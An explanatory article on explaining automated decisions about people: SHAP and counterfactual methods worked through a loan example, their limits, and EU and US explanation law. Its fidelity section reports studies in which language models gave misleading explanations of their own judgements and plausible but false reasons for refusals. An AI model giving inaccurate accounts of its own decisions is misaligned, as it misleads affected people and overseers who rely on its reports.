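# Explainability requirements for AI decisions: what they cost in accuracy and when they are worth it

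## How AI decisions are explained

An explanation requirement is a legal or internal rule that obliges an organisation to give reasons for decisions it makes with artificial intelligence (AI). Such rules mostly concern decisions that can do a person real harm, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job candidate or stopping a public benefit. Supporters expect the reasons to expose mistakes and help people challenge decisions. Critics doubt that the reasons are accurate or useful enough to justify requiring them, and some would rather insist on simple models or check results instead of reasons. Part of the dispute arises because "explanation" covers several methods that work and fail in different ways.

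### Decision systems and their errors

An AI decision system takes in data about a person or an event and produces a decision or a recommendation. Its main component is usually a model, a mathematical rule that a computer has fitted to past cases and that turns the data (the model's inputs) into a score or a probability. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a system may also combine several models and add business rules, blacklists and whitelists. An accurate explanation of the model can therefore miss the reason for a particular refusal.

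Some AI systems make decisions alone, others advise staff who can disagree, and many fall between the two. The fraud-detection system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) screens about 4.2 million payments a day and blocks suspicious ones automatically, but an analyst can override the block.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right, so it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. When a lender's model looks for people who will default, a false positive is an applicant who would have repaid but is marked as a defaulter, which harms the applicant. A false negative is a borrower whom the model passes and who then defaults, which mostly harms the lender. Accuracy can be high even when a system makes many mistakes of either kind. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) uses a public set of 32,581 loan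 applications in which 78% of borrowers repaid. A program that predicted repayment for everybody in that set would be 78% accurate but would catch no defaults. In the fraud system above, about 0.08% of payments are fraudulent. The system catches 83% of frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. On a typical day this works out at roughly 570 missed frauds and 1,140 honest payments stopped, with an accuracy above 99.9%.

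### Readable models and black boxes

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the following formula and requires 400 points for a loan:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands + 10 × years at current address − 50 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40,000, three years at the address and one missed payment scores 300 + 80 + 30 − 50 = 360, and the lender refuses. Anyone who has the formula can check the sum. The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to read directly. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the term more broadly as a model that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand. These constraints differ between fields. For tables of data about people, they usually include keeping the number of inputs small. Standard examples include points systems like the lender's and small decision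 trees, which ask a short series of yes-or-no questions.

A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, either because the process is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Even the lender's formula would be a black box to applicants who could not see it. Complexity is the more common cause. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic with thousands or billions of fitted numbers. Organisations choose such models because they hope for better predictions, although researchers dispute whether readable models are less accurate.

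Black-box models are usually explained post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards. That account can be wrong. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and inferred that race was important to COMPAS too, over and above age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider that inference faulty, though how COMPAS does depend on race remains unclear. ProPublica wanted what *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) calls a global explanation, which describes a model as a whole. Someone who has just been refused a loan normally wants a local explanation, which accounts for a single decision.

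### Feature contributions

The most widely used local method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it, with the model's inputs as the players.

The calculation starts from a base value, which is the average prediction before anything is known about the applicant. It then adds the applicant's details one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the size of a change can depend on which details were added earlier, the method averages the changes over every possible order. If the model is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently, the order makes no difference, and each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between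 the applicant's value and the average value.

Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 45,000, has lived at their address for five years and has 0.2 missed payments, which gives a score of 430. The refused applicant's score of 360 then breaks down as follows.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | 2 | −10 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5 | 10 | −20 |
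| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −50 | −40 |
| Score | 360 | 430 | | −70 |

The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two scores, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The missed payment lowered the score the most.

These numbers depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with someone who earns 60,000 and is otherwise identical, and who therefore scores 400, the same applicant has a contribution of −40 from income and zero from the other two inputs. Both breakdowns are correct. A contribution also does not equal the number of points the applicant would gain by fixing the problem. The missed payment contributes −40 because the average applicant has 0.2 missed payments, but without it the applicant would score 50 points higher.

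### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without comparing the applicant to an average one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program changes the person's data and reruns the model, searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision while everything else stays fixed. This doesn't require publishing the model or understanding how it works internally.

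One counterfactual for the invented applicant is a clean payment record. With no missed payment, the score would be 410 and the lender would approve the loan. Other counterfactuals would bring the score to exactly 400: an income of 60,000, seven years at the address, or an income of 50,000 combined with five years at the address. Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a year at an address against a thousand in income, and the formula does not determine that. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, taking into account what the person can change.

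They give counterfactuals three purposes: to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one next time. The clean-record counterfactual is useful for contesting the decision if the missed payment is a clerical error, since the applicant learns exactly which entry to dispute. If the payment really was missed, the statement is still true but much less useful. Martens and colleagues also distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, and a counterfactual explains only the first. For example, moving house less often would raise the applicant's score whether or not it made repayment more likely.

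### Reasons in plain language

Few loan applicants can do much with a table of contributions, so some systems have a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turn the table into a letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the procedure. Software computes the SHAP values and puts the three largest in a prompt, along with the applicant's details, the typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the cut-off, and instructions on content and style. For the invented applicant, the resulting letter might read: "Your score of 360 is below the 400 we require. The main reason is a missed payment on your record. Your short time at your current address also counted against you."

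To test how often language models explain decisions correctly, Van den Bulck and colleagues had five of them explain 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. The best model correctly stated whether a factor had helped or hurt the person for 98.6% of the reasons, while the two small models did so for only 71% and 76%. Most errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, in which a fact that had helped the person is given as a reason for the refusal because it sounds like one. In a dataset of Saudi employees, for example, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini, one of the small models, presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Pratama and Tseng found the same fault in a loan explanation from an even smaller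 model, which got the direction of three out of four factors backwards despite a tightly restricted prompt. They conclude that a person or a program has to check the text after the model has written it.

A letter can also pass that check and still mislead the reader about what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets over the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact bars admission. A language model given the rules cited only the assets, so a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again. The invented applicant would be in the same position if the lender also rejected anyone with under four years at an address. Across 20 language models, when several reasons applied, checking whether the stated reasons were correct detected this failure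 no better than chance. The leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough reasons in 92 to 99% of such refusals that fixing them would reverse the decision. For refusals with four or more independent grounds, the rate was below 80% in six of nine runs with leading or reasoning models.

### From three inputs to hundreds

The lender's formula is unusually easy to explain because each input adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others. Black-box models seldom work this way. If the formula instead subtracted 50 points for a missed payment only when the person had less than five years at their address, the applicant would still score 360. Someone with the same income, five years at their address and no missed payments would score 430. If the shorter residence is counted first, it lowers the score by 20 points and the missed payment then lowers it by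 50. If the missed payment is counted first, it subtracts nothing and the shorter residence then subtracts 70. SHAP averages the two orders and reports −45 for residence and −25 for the missed payment.

A clean record would raise the score to 410, but an applicant who took the −25 at face value would expect it to reach only 385, still short of 400. The arithmetic is correct, but a single number per input cannot show an effect that depends on two inputs together. *TT-FSI* (2026) traces this limit of standard SHAP to the method's additive form.

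There is also the sheer amount of calculation. For one input i out of d, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, v(S) is the prediction from the inputs in S alone, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With three inputs there are eight sets to evaluate. With 20 there are about a million, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard exact calculation beyond that point as generally infeasible. The fraud system has 87 inputs, which makes more than 10²⁶ sets. Most software therefore evaluates a random sample, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same case can name different inputs as the important ones.

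Models made of decision trees are an exception, because a shortcut computes their Shapley values exactly and quickly. Even exact values depend on how the program treats an input that is left out. It can fill the gap with values from the whole population, which may produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years. Or it can use only values from similar people, in which case inputs that tend to vary together share the credit. Sarpong and Commey show that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare in data about people.

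Results differ even more between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs to the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. About eight of the ten most important inputs were the same under both methods, but their order matched only loosely. A refusal letter that ranks its reasons would therefore depend partly on which method the lender used.

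Counterfactuals avoid the averaging, but applicants can read too much into them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whom a bank advises to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The applicant will naturally assume that saving more than that does no harm, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when the money is there. Both assumptions would be safe with the invented formula, because extra income or extra years can only raise the score. Either can fail with a random forest, and the applicant cannot tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank has. Günther and colleagues want providers to state these limits explicitly. Their sample card, for a small model of German loans, includes advice to save 100 Deutschmarks and a note that this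 advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account.

### Fidelity and fairness

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures it by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output in similar cases. In the study, 18 language models made judgements, such as whether an employee would soon leave, and then explained them. Other language models acted as observers and predicted each model's answer to a slightly altered case, with and without the explanation. If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they supply 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains were between 11 and 37%, whereas the lender's published formula would score 100%. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were so misleading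 that every observer predicted wrongly.

As language models have improved, they have done better at giving counterfactuals for their own decisions, meaning changes to the input that would have led to a different decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found these explanations uninformative at best and misleading at worst. The uninformative ones proposed changes so large that they were bound to alter the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better, but cautions against treating their answers as direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

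An explanation can have high fidelity even when the decision it explains is unfair. Outcome fairness concerns how errors and benefits are distributed between people and groups. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision or procedure to be, and a courteous letter may improve it without changing any scores. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that appears neutral produces markedly worse results for a protected group. Suppose that half of the lender's applicants were born abroad and have lived at their address for an average of three years, while the rest average seven, and that both groups have equal incomes and payment records. The formula doesn't use birthplace, but it scores the first group 40 points lower on average. A SHAP table for a foreign-born applicant with three years at their address would show −20 for that factor, which is accurate but doesn't reveal the gap between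 the groups.

Explanations can be worse for one group than for another. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini often misread this level of experience, so it got the direction of the most important reason right for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

### Who the explanation is for

The refused applicant wants to know what went wrong, whether the data were correct and what to do next. One or two counterfactuals cover most of that. A loan officer who sees the system's recommendation on screen must quickly judge whether to disregard the score, perhaps because the missed payment was the bank's own mistake. Feature contributions help the officer more than counterfactuals do, provided they arrive in time. The fraud system, for example, allows 200 milliseconds for the score and the explanation together.

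An auditor can do little with either, because disparate impact shows up only across thousands of decisions. Auditors need error rates by group and access to the model. Regulators want to be able to reconstruct any one decision long afterwards, so *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* lists tamper-evident logs as what they and compliance officers need. Developers use explanations to find faults in the model and want more technical detail than any of these groups.

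Martens and colleagues describe these interests as partly in conflict. Detail that helps a developer overwhelms an applicant, and a version simple enough for the applicant may fall short of what a regulator demands. Openness can also help fraudsters, because one who learns that round sums trigger a block will stop sending them. The organisation that writes the explanation has its own interests too, and usually has several true explanations to choose from. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank truthfully tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. It doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her had she been a man, which is the explanation an auditor would need.

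## What the law requires organisations to explain

European and American laws require organisations to explain many automated decisions, and more requirements begin in January 2027. In the European Union (EU), the requirements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation B covers credit, while Colorado and California have written broader rules. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

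| Rule | Decisions covered | When the explanation is due | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, normally within a month | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | On request | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on high-risk AI, such as credit scoring or recruitment | On request | 2 August 2026, with little practical reach so far |
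| Regulation B | Credit refusals and other adverse credit decisions, with or without AI | Within 30 days, or on request | 1970s |
| Colorado | Adverse decisions that automated technology materially influenced | Within 30 days of the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Significant decisions made without human involvement | Notice before use, details on request | 1 January 2027 |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

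Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the particular decision made about them, because the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding.

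The word "solely" also left a gap, because many companies buy a score from a credit agency and then make the decision themselves. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023 and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

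The ruling doesn't apply to a score that a loan officer weighs against other evidence. An organisation can therefore keep a decision outside Article 22 by adding human review, as long as the reviewer does more than approve the system's recommendation.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score, which showed very good credit standing.

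An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK was entitled to more information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had supplied nothing further. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert said she needed, among other things, her input data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

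The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The owner of a system must explain it even if it is complex, and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The Court added that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, so the invented applicant's lender might satisfy the GDPR by writing that a clean payment record would have secured the loan.

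The requirement to explain the calculation "actually applied" matters as much as the form of the explanation, so a clear letter about the wrong calculation would fail the test. If the agency had used a different profile from the one it showed CK, it had to explain why one made her look creditworthy and the other did not.

Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide the matter in advance with such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This protects companies from having to publish their models, but it means that CK may have to rely on an official to check the explanation for her. She was also unusually persistent, as the CJEU's judgment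 came more than five years after she won her first ruling, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

### Credit and high-risk AI in the EU

The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, goes further than the GDPR for ordinary consumer loans. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if it doesn't rely solely on that processing. The lender must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also respond and request a review. A lender whose loan officer makes the final decision therefore owes an explanation under the directive, even where it might owe none under Article 22 of the GDPR.

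The AI Act covers more fields. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and parts of policing. Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation has relied on the output of a listed system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human took part in the decision, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

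The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's other duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, the regulation moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which stays on the general timetable. The law firm Steptoe also notes that duties outside the targeted amendments keep their original dates.

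The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has little to apply to for now. It covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6(2), which gives the Annex III systems that status, is among the delayed provisions. An organisation that received a request today could reply that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, although one could argue that the list in Annex III is clear enough without Article 6(2). The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the delayed rules begin, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that keeps its 2025 scoring model unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, although the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive would still apply to it.

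The postponement also delays Article 26(11), which is in Section 3 and requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Until it applies in December 2027, people might have to request an explanation without knowing that such a system was used.

### Credit denials in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender that refuses an application must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender has the same duty whether a loan officer, a points system or a neural network makes the decision.

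The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short or explaining why the factor matters. It suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders may choose the reasons in several ways, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed.

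These two methods can give the same person different reasons. Compared with all applicants, the invented applicant lost the most points for the missed payment, so it comes first. But if the comparison is with people who just reach 400 points, and they average an income of 50,000, five years at their address and one missed payment, the applicant lost 20 points each for income and residence and none for the missed payment. A letter based on this second comparison would leave out the missed payment, even though removing it would be enough to secure the loan. If the missed payment had been recorded by mistake, the letter would give the applicant no hint of it.

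The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The circulars interpret the regulation and create no new duties, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

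### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Organisations must give notice that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, explain the person's rights and say how to request more information.

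The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have the decision reviewed by a human with authority to change it. The reviewer has to understand the principal factors behind the output and may not simply default to it. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. In the invented case, the applicant could have a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected but could not demand a different score by arguing that the formula is unreasonable.

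The requirement that the 30-day notice give reasons for the outcome comes from the August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), not from the Act itself. Under the draft, the notice must state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason rests on an inference, the organisation must identify the inference and the data behind it, and if it rests on a score, the organisation must show the person the score. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who doubles a tenant's deposit must disclose a predicted risk of property damage of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. The standard is still modest in places, since it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough without any indication of which way either factor counted.

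Business groups object to this kind of addition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, acknowledges improvements in a revised draft of 6 October in its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). But it argues that several provisions still exceed the Act and that the state has published no estimate of their cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

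The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's earlier AI law, which the new Act replaces. The case could delay the new Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was suspended. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both Colorado's and California's duties.

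Enforcement will probably be light. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, so an applicant who receives a useless letter cannot sue over it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

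California's rules under its consumer privacy law require more detail in fewer cases. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision. Covered businesses must say beforehand which categories of data affect the output and how they will use it. On request, they must explain how the system processed the person's information to produce its output. Subject to exceptions, they must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

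A recruiter who uses a ranking as one input among several could therefore have to notify rejected candidates in Colorado but owe them nothing in California. A business close to the legal threshold in California can also choose between explaining its system and putting a qualified person in charge of the decision.

### Reasons without a prescribed model

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. The CJEU said companies need not disclose the full algorithm. Regulation B allows any method of selecting reasons, as long as it identifies the real ones, and Colorado's Act protects source code, model weights and other trade secrets. An organisation may use a black-box model with a post hoc explanation if the explanation is accurate.

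That condition could still rule out some products. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) warns employers that Colorado's proposed rules would bar them from using a hiring tool for decisions in the state if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons for an individual output. The CFPB's 2022 circular took the same position on credit decisions. This puts pressure on vendors, who can switch to a simpler model or add an explanation method such as SHAP to the existing one.

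The second option is cheaper to adopt but harder to verify. None of the rules sets a minimum level of fidelity or specifies which explanation method to trust when two of them rank the reasons differently. A regulator can easily spot a letter that cites "internal policies", but it would need access to the model and someone able to test it to find out whether "length of employment" was really a principal reason.

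Fraud detection is largely exempt from the newer duties. Annex III leaves it out of the credit-scoring category, and Colorado's Act excludes it from the decisions that require a notice. These exemptions avoid tipping off fraudsters, but customers whose legitimate payments are blocked would get no explanation under Colorado's Act. In the EU, they would have to show that the blocked payment affected them significantly enough for the GDPR to apply.

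### The shift away from duties about outcomes

In 2026 several governments weakened or postponed duties concerning the effects of AI decisions while keeping duties to explain those decisions. The clearest case is Colorado, whose 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Lathrop GPM, a law firm, businesses criticised the law's broad requirements for risk management and impact assessments. The legislature replaced the law before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the new bill, shows final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

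Colorado dropped the duty to look for discrimination in advance, but discrimination remains illegal there. The new Act confirms that people can sue both developers and users of AI under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. Someone who suspects discrimination must now bring a case, and the notice they receive describes only the decision about them.

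Until July 2026, a lender could be liable under Regulation B, a federal credit rule, for disparate impact without sufficient business justification. An amendment that took effect on 21 July removed that liability. When the CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, it argued that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. Opponents replied that lenders seldom leave evidence of intent, least of all when a model has found the pattern by itself. Intentional discrimination is still unlawful, and lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit. Congress put that duty in the Act, so the CFPB cannot repeal it by amending a regulation.

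In Europe, the same tendency has so far led to delay. The duties that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed to December 2027 include examining training data for bias. The regulation lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it states expressly that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British organisations must still tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

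Businesses have practical reasons to prefer the duties that survived. A company can check whether it sent a notice on time, but whether it took "reasonable care" against discrimination depends on what a court later considers reasonable. Notices also help people find errors in their own records that a statistical audit may miss. But they are a poor substitute for the duties that governments dropped. The invented lender's formula, for example, gives applicants born abroad lower scores on average because of their shorter residence. Under Regulation B, the lender can accurately and lawfully tell each of them that the reason was "length of residence". Since 21 July, the lender has no longer been liable under the regulation for the gap in scores unless someone can show that it was intended.

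## The case for a right to reasons

Some philosophers argue that organisations owe people reasons for serious decisions, even if giving them improves nothing on average. Their main argument is that people must be able to contest serious decisions made about them, and that they cannot find specific grounds for doing so without knowing the reasons. The practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected is called contestability, and on this view people are entitled to it whether or not many challenges succeed.

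### Two refused claims

Suppose a benefits office pays a housing allowance to people who earn at most €1,200 a month, and refuses two claimants. It tells Ana, "Your declared income is €400 too high." It tells Ben only that he is "high risk", the output of a black-box model fitted to past claims.

Ana can compare the €1,600 on her form with her payslips. If she entered a one-off holiday payment as monthly pay, she can send the payslips and ask for a correction. If the figure includes travel costs that her employer refunded, she can argue that refunds are not income. If the office is right on both points, she knows that an appeal would waste her time and that she will qualify if her hours fall. She can also write to her member of parliament to argue that the limit is too low.

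Ben can do much less. The model may have attributed another man's debts to him, misread a gap in his employment or found something true and relevant. He can send the office every document he owns, but he doesn't know which one matters or when it would make sense to reapply. Telling him that his data resemble those of past claimants who were overpaid wouldn't help. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, discusses a similar explanation of why an algorithm labels a convicted criminal high-risk. The explanation is true, but nobody can use it to judge whether the label is justified.

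Real claimants have been in Ben's position. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes a pilot programme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received refusals for "failure to cooperate". Before the pilot, they could phone a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but a state senator complained that they now had nobody to call.

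### The argument from outcomes

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) separates arguments about outcomes from arguments about procedure. He addresses the outcome-based arguments to critics who think that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. He replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because in serious matters a person usually makes the final decision using the system's output.

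In one experiment Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Professional recruiters made the opposite mistake and relied too much on the system. Those with an 85% accurate system chose less well than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time on the task. Buijsman expects good explanations to reduce both problems, because a person who sees why a system recommends something can check it with less effort.

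The evidence for this is thin, as Buijsman acknowledges. In most experiments, feature contributions and counterfactuals have improved people's decisions little or not at all. He points out that these explanations also failed to improve people's understanding of the system, so the experiments are weak evidence about how real understanding would affect decisions. In a few studies, researchers designed explanations to make a specific task easier to check, and people then followed wrong advice less often. Buijsman's reading of the results is reasonable, but it supports tailor-made explanations more than the standard methods that most organisations would use to comply with the law.

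His other outcome-based argument is that explanations help people correct mistakes. Without an explanation, Ben could still correct a wrong entry if he saw his data, and published error rates would help him argue that the model is unreliable. But to dispute what the office inferred from facts he accepts, he has to know the inference. Buijsman considers a proposal to let people suggest a different decision rule and test it against the existing one. He objects that with an opaque model nobody knows exactly which cases the existing rule would approve. Finding another system that would have approved Ben also doesn't show that the other system is better.

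Explanations could also help developers prevent mistakes from recurring, although Buijsman admits this may be partly wishful thinking. Even when developers know why a model failed, they can often do little except retrain it on different data. He also accepts that the outcome-based argument gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results despite all these problems.

### Respect, planning and holding officials to account

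The procedural arguments are meant to hold even in that case. One appeals to respect. Buijsman quotes the legal theorists Meyerson and Mackenzie, who think defendants should have a chance to be heard even when the court would reach the right result anyway. Giving reasons shows similar respect because it treats the person as someone who can assess and answer them. Ben, unlike Ana, has no reasons to answer. Experiments on perceived fairness can't settle whether the office has given him what it owes him.

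Another argument is that people need to know the reasons for decisions so they can plan their lives. Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opaque decisions about important matters threaten people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. Ana can work out whether an extra shift would make her lose the allowance, but Ben can't tell whether changing jobs or moving in with his sister would make him look riskier. Vredenburgh adds that long-term planning is rational only for people who are fairly confident that they can get mistakes corrected.

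She uses "informed self-advocacy" to mean planning, correcting mistakes and having a say in the rules. In her view, people have a strong claim to it when an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it. This applies to benefits offices, courts and private institutions that control important goods such as credit, whether or not they use computers.

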